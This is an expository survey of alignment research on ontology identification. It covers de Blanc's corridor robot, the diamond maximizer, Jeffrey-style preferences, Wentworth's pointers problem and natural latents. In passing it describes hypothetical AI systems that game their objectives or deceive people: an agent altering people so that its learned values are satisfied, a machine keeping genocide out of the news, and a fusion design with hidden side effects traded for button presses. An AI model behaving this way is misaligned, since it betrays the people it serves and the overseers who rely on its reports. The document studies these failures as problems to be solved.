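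In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) warns that an agent whose utility depends on statistically learned human values might corrupt the source of that utility by changing the people. An accurate world model would not prevent this, because the altered people really would be satisfied. Hibbard proposes judging outcomes at one time by the values that people hold at another.

Hibbard's approach depends most on the assumption that the goal's description will match something in the learned model. His paper assumes a matching algorithm without specifying one. Matching is easy in the first example, where the goal refers to "the environment variable that is not observed" and the sensors show two of the model's three variables. The description would fit two variables if the sensors showed only one, and none if they showed all three. With no match, the agent would have no goal until it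 learned a different model. Hibbard's more realistic goal is that a man called John Smith should be healthy. The model might represent his health as dozens of separate quantities, or it might group him with everyone else in his town. It might also contain a variable for what his medical records show, which would fit the description well and bring back the problem of the faulty scanner.

Hibbard expects an agent in the physical world to keep learning after its training period, and he accepts that even a correct match between the description and the model may change as the agent learns. His agent has to find its goal again each time it adopts a new model, while AIXI avoids this problem because its reward means the same under every program.

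## When the world model is replaced: the longer corridor and the diamond maximizer

De Blanc studied an agent that, unlike Hibbard's, has no procedure for finding its goal again in a new model. Its designer wrote a utility function that gives a number to each state in the agent's world model. When the agent replaces the model with a better one, the function has no values for the new states, so the agent cannot compare plans until those states have values. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis.

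He gives the example of an agent that knows only classical physics and must keep a region of space at a particular temperature. Its utility function calculates the temperature from the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, the model may contain nothing the function can use as input.

A designer could avoid the crisis by defining the goal on observations, as AIXI does, or by never letting the model change, but an agent with a fixed model cannot become very capable. De Blanc wanted a general procedure for translating a utility function written for a model the designer understands into the terms of any other model.

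### A corridor with an extra cell

His test case is a robot in a corridor. In the robot's first model, the corridor has four cells. The robot can move left or right, and if it tries to move past an end, it stays where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the utilities of the four cells are (0, 0, 0, 1). Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells.

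De Blanc finds it most plausible that the robot should still stand at the right end. He can just about imagine a case for standing one step short of it, because the corridor is longer than expected, but any other answer seems wrong to him.

To translate the goal, he looks for a map φ that takes each new cell to the old cells it corresponds to. The map runs backwards, from new to old, because the utility function only accepts old cells as input. It is also probabilistic, so a new cell can correspond partly to one old cell and partly to another. The utility of a new cell *j* is then an average of the old utilities:

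U₁(j) = Σ_i U₀(i) · φ(i, j),

where φ(i, j) is the probability that φ assigns to old cell *i* when given new cell *j*. A new cell that φ splits evenly between an old cell worth 0 and an old cell worth 1 gets a utility of 0.5.

The difficult part is choosing φ. De Blanc asks that it depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled. It should match the models exactly if they have the same structure, and almost exactly if their structures are nearly the same. Two models of the same reality are likely to resemble each other, so he looks for the map that comes closest to an exact match.

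He measures closeness by how well each model can simulate the other. This requires a second map, from old cells to new ones, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. To predict a move in the five-cell corridor using the four-cell model, one translates the starting cell with φ, makes the move in the old model and translates the result back with φ⁻¹. This prediction should be close to the five-cell model's own. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also agree, after translation, about what the robot will see.

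The standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ_i P(i) · log(P(i)/Q(i)).

The divergence is zero when Q equals P, and it grows as Q gives a lower probability to an outcome that is likely under P. If an outcome has probability 1 under P and 0.5 under Q, the divergence is about 0.69. If its probability under Q is 0.01, the divergence is about 4.6. De Blanc takes a model's own predictions as P and the predictions that go through the other model as Q.

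Let T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ be the tables that give the probabilities of moving between cells under action *x* in the old and new models, and let A₀ and A₁ be the tables that give the probability of each observation in each cell. The quantity to minimize is

Σ_x D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ_x D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹),

where D adds up the divergences of all the columns of a table, and each product applies its rightmost table first. De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each of the two observation terms, which would make the sizes of the tables incompatible, so the terms here follow his description in words.

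He searched for the two maps by hill climbing. The program starts from random values, makes small changes and keeps the ones that improve the score until it can find no more. Such a search often gets stuck at a solution that is only the best in its neighbourhood, and this one found several. The best of ten runs gave this φ:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Old 1** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
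| **Old 2** | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| **Old 3** | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| **Old 4** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ends of the new corridor correspond to the ends of the old one, and the cells next to the new ends correspond to the cells next to the old ends. The new middle cell has no counterpart, so the map splits it almost evenly between the two old middle cells.

### One goal that survives and one that blurs

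With utilities of (0, 0, 0, 1), the formula returns the bottom row of the table, so the new utilities are (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). The goal of standing at the right end carries over exactly, as de Blanc hoped.

This is an easy case, though. In each model only one cell produces the "right end" observation, so a map that matched the new right end to any cell but the old right end would get the observations wrong and score badly. A robot whose goal was just to see that observation would have ended up in the same place.

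Suppose instead that the goal was to stand in the third of the four cells, with utilities of (0, 0, 1, 0). The formula then selects the third row, giving new utilities of (0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0). The robot will head for the fourth cell, next to the right end, and value the middle cell about half as much.

Whether it should do so depends on why the designer chose the third cell. If she wanted the robot one step from the right end, where there is a power socket, the fourth cell is correct. If she wanted it two steps from the left end, opposite a door, the middle cell is correct, and the robot will stand in the wrong place. In the four-cell model, both descriptions refer to the same cell, and (0, 0, 1, 0) records only the cell. No method that uses only the two models and the utilities can determine which description she had in mind.

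The simulation is also less accurate than the map φ suggests. When the robot moves right from the new middle cell, it should arrive in the fourth cell for certain. In the simulation, φ first splits the middle cell between old cells 2 and 3, and the old model then moves these to old cells 3 and 4. The map φ⁻¹ sends old cell 4 to the new right end, and old cell 3 to the new fourth cell with probability 0.715. Since old cell 3 has probability 0.503, the prediction gives the fourth cell a probability of only 0.503 × 0.715 ≈ 0.36, and the right end 0.496.

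De Blanc observes that a state translated into the other model and back nearly returns to where it started. This is roughly true of the old cells, since even the two middle ones come back as themselves about 85 per cent of the time. The new middle cell comes back as itself only 28 per cent of the time and otherwise usually comes back as one of its neighbours.

He presents the method as a first attempt. It is ad hoc, covers only models with a finite number of states, and needs too much computation for large ones. It also assumes that the robot's sensors and motors stay the same. He suggests that a designer could list a family of possible models and translate the utility function to all of them before switching the agent on, but she cannot list models whose terms she does not yet know.

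Some changes of model may call for no translation. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that researchers have used one name for several problems of very different difficulty. The corridor is a change of granularity, in which the new model describes the same surroundings in more detail. Context can also change while the level of detail stays the same, as when a robot that points at things moves to a country where pointing is an insult. And a goal may turn out to have no basis, like an instruction to find the sister of someone who has none. De Blanc's method would handle this last case badly, because φ has to match every new state to some old state, even when nothing in the new model corresponds to the sister.

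### The diamond maximizer

The diamond maximizer is a thought experiment about an agent whose eventual world model nobody can examine in advance, whereas de Blanc could examine both corridors. It comes from Arbital, a website Eliezer Yudkowsky started to explain problems in AI safety. The task in Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* is to write a program that would make as much diamond as physically possible if it ran on an unimaginably large computer.

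The goal is deliberately simple and doesn't require anyone to define happiness or fairness. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons. In the simplest version, the computer is outside the physical world and the agent meets no others like itself. According to Arbital, the main difficulty left is then to connect the word "diamond" to the agent's world model, which it calls the ontology identification problem.

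Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* splits this difficulty in two. With an unknown substrate, the designer does not know what the world is ultimately made of. She can define carbon by its protons and protons by their quarks, but quarks may be made of something physicists have not discovered. With an unknown representation, she may know all the physics and still be unable to tell which parts of the agent's model represent diamonds. A learned model might spread the information about one diamond over thousands of numbers, none of which means "carbon".

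AIXI's world models are an extreme case of unknown representation. The only parts of its programs that anyone can interpret are the predicted inputs, such as the bits from a webcam. One successful program might simulate a universe in which a civilization evolves and predicts AIXI's webcam. To count the real diamonds, someone would have to find that civilization inside the program and decode its thoughts, which would work only if the civilization had kept track of diamonds.

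### An agent that believes only in atoms

A designer could avoid the problem of representation by fixing the model's format herself. Arbital describes a hypothetical variant of AIXI that considers only universes made of classical atoms, the kind physicists believed in around 1900. The model represents each atom as a number for its type (6 for carbon) followed by a list of the atoms it is bonded to. For any future the agent considers, the utility function counts the 6s whose lists contain exactly four 6s.

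If this agent ran in the real world, it would soon encounter evidence of nuclear and quantum physics. It has no hypothesis in which such physics is fundamental, so it would look for the simplest arrangement of classical atoms that could produce the same evidence. According to Arbital, it would probably settle on a gigantic computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates a quantum world and sends the results to the agent's webcam. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the universe that contains the computer. How it would act is far from obvious, but it would assign no value to diamonds in the quantum world.

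This agent refuses to consider the correct physics, but considering it might not change the agent's choices. Suppose it did consider universes made of quarks, and its utility function gave every one of them the same score because none contains a basic object of type 6. Those universes would add the same amount to the expected utility of every action, so they would never affect its choice. The agent would behave exactly as if it gave them a probability of zero. Arbital describes this agent as caring only about fundamental carbon.

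A real agent would run into the problem long before it discovered new physics. It could not track every atom, so it would think in terms of wings when designing an aircraft and atoms when doing chemistry. As it learned, it would find more efficient ways to represent diamonds, and each time the utility function would have to be connected to the new representation. Arbital calls this utility rebinding and says nobody has proposed a formula for it.

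Arbital's main suggestion is to restrict the agent to models written in a language that people can search, with recognizable objects, causes and categories. The designer could then write a program that looks for things with the structure of carbon, each bonded to four similar things in a tetrahedron, and run it again whenever the model changes. Hibbard's matching algorithm would have to do much the same thing. The approach works only if the best models in that language have a category for diamond, and later work on "natural latents" is an attempt to establish when different models must share a category. If the search finds several candidates, the agent could ask its programmers, but it would also have to find the programmers in the new model.

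A commenter on Arbital's page thinks the problem comes only from the choice of example. Diamond is so simple to define that people are tempted to write the definition straight into the model, an approach the commenter thinks won't work anyway. An agent that had learned from its observations what a programmer is could use the same method to find programmers under a new physics. The commenter adds that Nick Bostrom independently arrived at the same objection.

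The objection seems right about hand-written definitions. An agent that keeps its evidence about what people meant, along with its conclusion, is better off than de Blanc's robot, which has only the conclusion. If the designer had told the robot about the power socket, it could have worked out which cell to stand in. But old evidence may not settle a new case. An agent that discovers neutrons finds that some carbon atoms, called carbon-14, have two more than ordinary ones and form the same bonds. Arbital's definition counts them as carbon because it allows any number of neutrons, but whoever wrote it already knew about isotopes. A thousand photographs labelled "diamond" would not show whether the labeller cares about neutrons.

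### Rescuing the utility function

People's world models have changed many times, yet most people still care about roughly the same things. Yudkowsky turns this observation into a rule in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, which holds that if something you value turns out to be made of parts, you should by default value those parts, arranged that way, just as you valued the whole.

Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake, and physicists then proved that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Someone might conclude, in despair, that the universe contains no real warmth, only moving particles. According to Yudkowsky, this person has confused a fact with a value judgement. Heat is not a basic ingredient of physics, but bathwater is still as warm as it was before the discovery. The claim that only basic ingredients can be worth anything is a separate value judgement, and a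 strange one, since nobody had reason to expect physics to be built from the categories that human emotions respond to.

Under the rule, the diamond maximizer goes on making diamonds after learning about protons, as most people would want. The rule works best when the old thing and the new thing match as closely as heat and molecular motion do. If people had valued the heat of a fire and the heat of a chilli pepper as one thing, and then discovered that the two have little in common physically, the rule would not determine whether to value both, one or neither.

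When a theory is replaced, it is sometimes better to return to the feeling behind a value than to translate the value into the new theory. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that heat was a fluid called caloric. A person who had come to value caloric because she enjoyed warmth would be foolish to look for the most similar thing in modern physics, which might be electricity. She can go back to her pleasure in warmth. De Blanc's robot cannot do this, because it has no earlier attitude behind its four numbers.

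Yudkowsky does not claim that rationality forces anyone to accept the rule. He compares someone who is confused about warmth with two people who have resolved the confusion, one who has stopped caring about warmth and one who now cares about molecular motion. Both are consistent, and neither wants to become like the other. Consistency alone therefore doesn't determine which of them the confused person should become, so Yudkowsky appeals to her sense that it would be silly to end up valuing nothing. A human may well have this sense, but a machine would have it only if its designer put it there, which would require the missing formula for rebinding.

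### Preferences about events

Abram Demski suspects that the trouble starts with assuming that utility belongs to complete descriptions of the world. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski, 2020) criticizes a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, a possible world is a full specification of the universe's basic ingredients, such as the position and momentum of every particle. A rational agent's preferences are a computable function that takes a world and returns a number. An agent that cares about diamonds needs a function that can detect them in a list of particles, and the detector stops working if the particles turn out not to be basic.

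Demski's alternative builds on a theory that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey published in 1965. Savage kept the objects of belief apart from the objects of desire. In Jeffrey's theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, an agent both believes and desires propositions, such as "it will rain" or "Anna leaves her umbrella at home". The desirability of a proposition *p* is the average desirability of the ways in which it could come true:

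Des(p) = Σ_i Des(p_i) · P(p_i | p),

where the *p_i* are ways for *p* to be true, exactly one of which must hold if *p* does. For Anna's choice about the umbrella, this gives the same totals as the expected utility formula.

The difference is in what her 10 for staying dry with her hands free stands for. For Savage it is the utility of a final outcome. For Jeffrey, staying dry is one more proposition that can come true in different ways, perhaps with a friend along the route or without one, and 10 is the average over those. The agent can divide any proposition further and never has to reach the bottom. For two propositions X and Y that cannot both be true, the rule becomes

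Des(X or Y) = [P(X) · Des(X) + P(Y) · Des(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)].

So "X or Y" can never be better than both X and Y, or worse than both. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives the example of someone who prefers one museum in Los Angeles to another. The prospect of visiting one of them, without knowing which, has to rank between the two.

This requirement on preferences is called Averaging. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that we can represent an agent as maximizing desirability if its preferences satisfy Averaging, completeness, transitivity, continuity and an axiom called Impartiality. Impartiality lets us tell from an agent's preferences when it finds two propositions equally probable. Jeffrey admitted that this axiom "is there because we need it". Even with all these axioms, the same preferences can fit two sets of beliefs that disagree about which of two propositions is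 more likely.

The theory appeals to Demski because it doesn't require complete worlds. Bolker's theorem even assumes there are none, since every proposition can be divided further. Chairs and quarks have the same status, because the agent infers both from its experience. A diamond maximizer of this kind could value "there is a diamond in this box" without any beliefs about what carbon is made of.

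Demski also argues that this approach can handle preferences that the reductive view rules out. Suppose that pressing a button on any day, however late, is worth 10 and never pressing it is worth −10. No program can compute this utility from a complete description of an endless future, because however many days it checks without finding a press, there could be one later. An agent that works with expectations only needs a probability. Say it starts out 90 per cent sure that it will press the button eventually, and thinks the first press is half as likely to come on each day as on the day before. The expected utility is 8 at the start, about 6.4 after one day without a press and about 0.6 after three. Pressing the button now is worth 10, so the agent presses it.

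A reader who reviewed Demski's essay accepts that the ontology problem is real but thinks that Jeffrey's theory offers only a hint of a solution. A full solution would have to specify the language in which the agent states its propositions and how their desirability changes as the agent learns. The reader also gives a version of the button example in which the expectation itself is uncomputable. A randomly chosen program runs, and the button is pressed when the program halts. Computing the probability that the button is ever pressed would require solving the halting problem, which no computer can do.

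The first criticism is more serious here. An agent that adds quarks to a model that already contains diamonds keeps its old propositions and their desirability, which is an advantage over de Blanc's robot. But if the agent replaces one neural network with another, someone still has to find the proposition about diamonds in the new network, which is the problem of unknown representation again.

### What is a carbon-14 diamond worth?

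Even when the old propositions survive, the agent has to decide what to think of new ones. Take an agent that gives "this stone is a diamond" a desirability of 10. It then learns about isotopes and hears that a supplier makes one diamond in ten from carbon-14. If the desirability of diamonds in general stays at 10, Averaging requires that

0.9 · Des(ordinary diamond) + 0.1 · Des(carbon-14 diamond) = 10.

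This is one equation with two unknowns. The agent could value both kinds at 10. It could value carbon-14 diamonds at 0 and ordinary ones at about 11.1, and give up resources to avoid the new kind. It could also value carbon-14 diamonds at 55 and ordinary ones at 5, and collect only carbon-14 diamonds. All three agents are coherent, and they agreed about everything before they heard of isotopes. Yudkowsky's rule would favour the first, but it is an addition to Jeffrey's axioms.

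The axioms don't even require the agent to keep valuing diamonds in general at 10. It might decide that it had wanted ordinary diamonds all along, keep those at 10, give the others 0 and lower its valuation of diamonds in general to 9. Averaging constrains an agent's preferences at any one time, but not how they should change when it thinks of something new. Bolker's theorem doesn't help either, because it assumes the agent already ranks every proposition in its set, however finely divided, and an agent that has never heard of neutrons has no propositions about them to rank.

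Earlier valuations constrain the value of a discovery even less when it does not subdivide a familiar category. Suppose the agent thinks every clear stone is either diamond or quartz, then learns about moissanite, a third mineral. Moissanite is not a kind of diamond or quartz, so no earlier valuation limits what it can be worth to the agent.

Philosophers and economists have studied the same gap in the theory of belief. The usual advice to someone who learns a new fact is to change her beliefs no more than the fact requires. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, ask whether this advice can extend to someone who has just become aware of a new possibility. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø propose that she keep the ratios between her old probabilities. If she gave diamond a probability of 0.6 and quartz 0.4, and she now gives moissanite 0.1, the first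 two should fall to 0.54 and 0.36. Her old beliefs do not determine the 0.1, and the rule does not cover desires.

Karni and Vierø (2016) also model people who expect to discover things they cannot yet imagine and who assign a utility to such discoveries in advance. That utility can affect how willing they are to explore. But they assign it without any description of what they will find, so they cannot use it to decide whether carbon-14 diamonds are as good as ordinary ones.

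## Human values as functions of inferred things: the pointers problem

De Blanc's robot had to carry its own goal from an old model to a new one. A person who asks a machine for help has much the same difficulty, except that both models are in use at once. What she wants depends on how she sees the world, but the machine plans with its own model. Wentworth (2020) argued in *The Pointers Problem* that this makes it hard to say what a machine would be learning if it learned what people value.

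### Caring about things nobody observes

As a stand-in for a person, Wentworth uses an ideal expected-utility maximizer. Its world model is a network of variables X, linked by cause and effect, and it takes the action *a* that maximizes

E[u(X) | do(A = a)].

A is the agent's action. The "do" means the agent itself sets A, so the model predicts the action's effects without treating the action as evidence about earlier events. Otherwise this is the usual expected utility formula.

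Only a few of the variables in X are observations, such as the light that reaches the agent's eyes. Most are latent, including trees, cars, other people and their moods. Human values are mostly about these latent variables, which observations do not fully determine. Even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it.

The agent cares about the true values of these latents, not its estimates of them. Someone may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living happily. She can calculate the expectation of u(X) but may never learn u(X) itself. Hibbard's example of the dogs in the kitchen illustrates the same attitude.

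The agent doesn't need to know u(X) to choose well, either. If its utility is the summed happiness of a thousand people, and its choice affects only one of them, it can compare its options by their effect on that person alone. It can therefore value the happiness of people it will never meet or think about.

The latent variables a person values belong to her model, and the world may contain nothing that matches them. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. She wants them to be happy, not just to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, a machine cannot help her by making them happy.

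The pointers problem is to determine which functions of which variables, if any, in the world or in another agent's model correspond to the latent variables in a given agent's model. Part of the problem is to define "correspond" precisely enough that a machine could use it as an objective. The name comes from the way an agent's latent variables feel to it like pointers to real things. Wentworth thinks that some of them are, since even an alien with a very different model could notice that it learns something about other trees by examining one.

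Valuing ghosts' happiness is an awkward example because, if ghosts do not exist, none are unhappy. Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, fixes this by imagining a society whose members explain nearly all their values, such as honesty and not murdering relatives, as ways of keeping their ancestors' ghosts happy. A member who learns that ghosts do not exist could keep the values and drop the explanations. She could also drop everything she had justified by ghosts and keep only simple pleasures such as beauty and dancing. Or she could try to work out what she would have valued anyway, without trusting her first reaction to show what she really cares about.

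His other example is depression. People talk about it as if it were one hidden condition that produces many symptoms, but many psychologists believe it is a set of problems that reinforce each other. Suppose people could only think of it in the first way, and a machine had only the second model. The machine should be able to fight depression better than they can, but its model has no variable called "depression" to reduce. It would be a mistake for the machine to try to convince people that they are cured.

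### Ranking pictures and ranking actions

One way to avoid translating between models is to ask the person directly. Wentworth considers a machine that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. In some of these worlds a genocide is quietly taking place in a distant country. She ranks such a world low if the pictures include a news report of mass graves, but otherwise she ranks it as high as a peaceful world because she doesn't notice the genocide.

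Her rankings then fit the hypothesis that she dislikes news reports of mass graves. A machine that adopts this hypothesis can satisfy the preference it has inferred by keeping killings out of the news. She ranked the worlds by her estimate of u(X) given the pictures, but she cares about u(X) itself. More pictures would help only if they happened to show what matters to her, which the machine has not yet learned.

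The machine could instead describe the actions it might take and ask her to rank those. This resembles the move from rewards to Dewey's observation-utility maximizers, since she would now be judging plans instead of appearances. The quantity to maximize becomes

E[u(X) | do(A_AI = a)],

where A_AI is the machine's action and the expectation uses the person's model, because u is defined only there. For this to work, she needs enough processing power to trace the effects of each action, and a model accurate enough to get them right. The action also has to exist in her model. Someone in the Middle Ages could not have ranked proposals for genetic engineering, however carefully the machine described them.

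Accuracy is particularly hard to check here. One usually checks a model by comparing its predictions with observations, but for this purpose the model must get the latent variables right, and nobody can check that for a variable that may not correspond to anything. The machine also couldn't learn the answer by watching what she does, because her choices depend only on her estimates of those variables.

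The machine may therefore make bad predictions if it uses the person's model. Its own model predicts well but may not contain the inputs to her utility function. Improving that model does not help, since the problem may be in hers.

### Who decides what corresponds to what

Wentworth treats the problem as one of translation. Demski thinks this is not quite right. He points out that there may be no good translation, in which case he would want the machine to fail gracefully instead of using the least bad one. He also doubts that people have any particular reason to want a translation. In his view, the person's own preferences and standards have to determine what counts as a match.

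Demski considers the problem from the perspective of the person who wants help. She cannot follow the machine's model of depression, but she can watch the machine's results and study its design. She may come to believe that its estimates of how depressed someone is are more accurate than her own. People already trust experts in this way. He imagines a psychiatrist with a doctorate in research psychology and a Nobel prize for a new theory of depression, whose judgement you might well trust above your own.

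Demski's standard is that, according to the person's beliefs, the machine's estimate should correlate with the true value of the latent variable. He doesn't ask for a correlation with the person's estimate, because the machine could achieve that by fooling her. He proposes that the machine maximize her values using the models that, according to her beliefs, best track the things she cares about.

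This avoids matching two models variable by variable, and it gives the person a say in what happens when one of her concepts proves mistaken. It also gives her the difficult job of judging whether the machine is reliable about something she doesn't fully understand, and a machine that wanted her trust could try to influence that judgement. Wentworth accepts that no method of translation can determine what to do in cases such as the ghosts. But he expects such cases to be fairly rare and thinks a general method could report an error when it finds no match.

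Another objection is that Wentworth conflates the problem of understanding what people mean with the problem of caring about it. A commenter on his essay imagines a long conversation with an alien about happiness, after which the alien understands exactly what people mean by the word but still doesn't care whether anyone is happy. The commenter thinks this is a different problem from that of a child who believes in ghosts. An advanced AI would probably understand ordinary English, so the problem of understanding might solve itself, leaving only the problem of giving the AI the right motives.

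Wentworth replies that understanding is not enough. Suppose developers have trained a machine to maximize how often someone presses a button, and she promises to press it in return for the design of a fusion power plant. The machine may know exactly what she wants and still give her a design with side effects that she will notice only after pressing the button. To train it differently, the developers have to specify what she meant in a form that a training signal can use. A suitable variable in the machine's model makes this possible, but they still have to find it.

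The commenter seems right that solving one of the two problems doesn't guarantee solving the other. The pointers problem corresponds to the matching step in Hibbard's design, and an agent that completes that step could still have a utility function that refers to something else.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth's hope for a solution rests on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different minds in the same world will end up with many of the same concepts. In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he divides the hypothesis into three claims. The first is that many kinds of agents will converge on roughly the same high-level concepts, which he calls abstractions. The second is that these are mostly the concepts people already use. The third is that they mostly come from the small amount of information about any piece of the world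 that still matters far away from it.

A water bottle contains a huge number of molecules, but six numbers are enough to describe its position and orientation. Almost everything else about the molecules is lost in noise before it can affect anything across the room. An agent that wants to predict or influence distant things therefore has good reason to track those six numbers and ignore the rest.

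Children's learning offers some support. A baby can learn the word "apple" from one or two examples. There are 2^1,000,000 possible million-bit images, and a rule for recognizing apples has to classify every one of them. A learner with no prior idea of which rules are plausible would need a label for every image. Babies must therefore already be inclined to treat certain things as candidates for names before they learn the word. This doesn't show that a machine would have the same candidates, since babies share a brain design with the adults who teach them.

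### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives exact conditions under which one agent's concept must be present in another agent's model. The conditions concern a latent variable Λ and two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂.

A bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of trick coin. One kind lands heads 90 per cent of the time, and the other 10 per cent. Someone draws a coin and flips it ten times in the morning and ten times in the afternoon. X₁ is the list of morning results, X₂ is the list of afternoon results, and Λ is the kind of coin.

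The first condition is mediation. Once you know Λ, the two observables are independent:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

A run of heads in the morning makes heads more likely in the afternoon only because it is evidence of what kind of coin this is. If you already know the kind, the morning's results don't change the odds for the afternoon.

The second condition is redundancy. Each observable on its own must be enough to work out Λ, at least approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure what remains unknown by entropy, H, which is one bit for a fair coin toss and zero for a certainty:

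H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε,

where ε is a small number. Before any flips, the uncertainty about the kind of coin is one bit. It falls on average to 0.47 bits after one flip, 0.14 after three and about 0.003 after ten. Either session of ten flips therefore reveals the kind almost perfectly, whereas a session of one flip would not.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent, and it holds just enough information. If Λ also included the result of the first morning flip, it would still satisfy mediation but fail redundancy, because that result could not be inferred from the afternoon results. An empty Λ would be trivially redundant but fail mediation, because it would not explain the link between the morning and afternoon results.

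Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them differently. Alice's latent is which of the two kinds of coin it is, and Bob's is something else, perhaps the position of the coin's centre of gravity. If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, then Bob's latent determines Alice's.

The proof is short when both conditions hold exactly. Given any value of Bob's latent, the morning and afternoon results are independent. But Alice can work out her latent from either session, and she must get the same answer both times. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies. So each value of Bob's latent goes with a single value of Alice's.

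The converse holds too. Bob can use the complete list of morning results as his latent, since this trivially makes the two sessions independent, or he can use the complete list of afternoon results. If Alice wants her latent to be a function of his whatever he chooses, it must be a function of the morning results alone and also of the afternoon results alone, which is the redundancy condition.

When the conditions hold only approximately, so does the conclusion. Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with a second batch of 1,000 flips. The two answers nearly always agree unless the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, and on average the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first answer. The theorem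 then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most twice that much uncertainty about Carol's answer, or about 0.12 bits.

The theorem lets Alice check whether her latent is natural using only her own model, whereas de Blanc's method needs both models. A scientist could in principle use the same check to learn that her concept will carry over to theories nobody has thought of yet, provided those theories make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ and explain the connection between them.

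The theorem guarantees that if a user's concept of a tree is a natural latent over parts of the world that the machine also predicts and explains, then the machine's model determines the facts about trees as she understands them, whatever terms the model uses. It does not show where in the model to find those facts or how hard they are to calculate. Wentworth points out that a system could encrypt everything on the way in, decrypt it on the way out and still behave optimally. He expects training to favour simpler and more robust arrangements, but that is a further conjecture.

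### How many human concepts qualify?

A natural latent does not always exist. Wentworth and Lorell show that, in the exact case, one exists only if the two observables share some quantity that can be determined from either one alone, and are independent once that quantity is known. Temperature nearly meets these conditions, because any moderately large portion of a gas at equilibrium gives nearly the same estimate of it, and distant portions have little else in common. The heights of two sisters do not meet them. The heights are correlated because the sisters share parents, but you can't work out from either height exactly what the sisters inherited in common.

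Human values involve many concepts that look more like the sisters example than the gas example. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (June 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes Wentworth and Lorell for repeatedly using a few convenient examples, such as gases, dogs and biased coins, and for connecting them too loosely to the mathematics. They rarely discuss friendship, loyalty or goodness, although such concepts matter most for what people would want from a machine. The post proposes a standard set of test cases, like those programmers keep for their software. The cases range from balls, oranges and a volume of gas, through dogs in general and one dog called Fido, to monogamy and consciousness.

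The post only lists these cases and leaves finding their latents for later. Its readers suggest harder ones. One reader doubts that "chair" is a natural abstraction, because rocking chairs, stools and aeroplane seats have little in common except that one person can sit on them. Another proposes honesty. People who set poisoned ant traps deceive the ants, but hardly anyone would call them dishonest, perhaps because we don't regard ants as creatures we communicate with. This reader worries that a superintelligent machine might see humans in the same way. The machine could then share our concept of honesty without thinking it applied to its dealings with us.

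A follow-up by the same writer, *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* (2026), is more favorable to the theory but adds two difficulties. First, natural latents are particular to an environment, and language models have mostly observed text written by people, not the physical world. This casts doubt on the theorem's assumption that both agents predict the same observables. Second, a neural network may store many overlapping concepts in a compressed form. For example, the knowledge that a thrown object moves as one piece applies to balls and to much else, so it probably isn't stored under "ball". This makes it hard to look inside a network and check whether it uses a given latent.

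Wentworth and Lorell's theory also relies on the assumption that the two agents make identical predictions. Small errors in mediation and redundancy do little harm, but their *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) reports that small differences between the agents' predictions can do a great deal of harm.

For example, suppose two agents are about to receive a pair of random files, each a million bits long. The first agent is almost certain that the files will be identical, and the second is almost certain that they will be unrelated, but each gives the other possibility a probability of 2^(−50). The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is then at most about 50 bits, which is tiny for files of this size. Yet the first agent's natural latent is the entire file, while the second agent's contains nothing.

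In the LessWrong discussion of that result, a reader questions whether agents that learned from somewhat different data would ever differ in this way. The doubt is reasonable, since these two agents would agree as soon as they saw one pair of files. But the theory still has no guarantee for the ordinary case, where two agents have learned similar but not identical predictions.

As evidence for shared concepts, Wentworth and Lorell point out that people manage to talk to each other, that researchers find recognizable human concepts inside neural networks, and that researchers can often merge two separately trained networks into one that works. These findings make convergence plausible, but none shows that the shared concepts satisfy mediation and redundancy. Few people are working on the question. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a directory of AI safety research, estimates the equivalent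 of one to ten full-time researchers.

### Finding a glider

*Finding gliders in the game of life*, from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), presents a test case with a known correct answer. It uses the Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that, in empty space, reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps.

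Imagine scientists who know none of this. They have two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each detects only whether its own cell is alive and fires when it is, which happens on 0.1 per cent of steps. If the firings were unrelated, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on about 0.0001 per cent of steps, but it does so a hundred times as often. The scientists guess that something travels from A to B and call it a glider, though they have no idea what it looks like.

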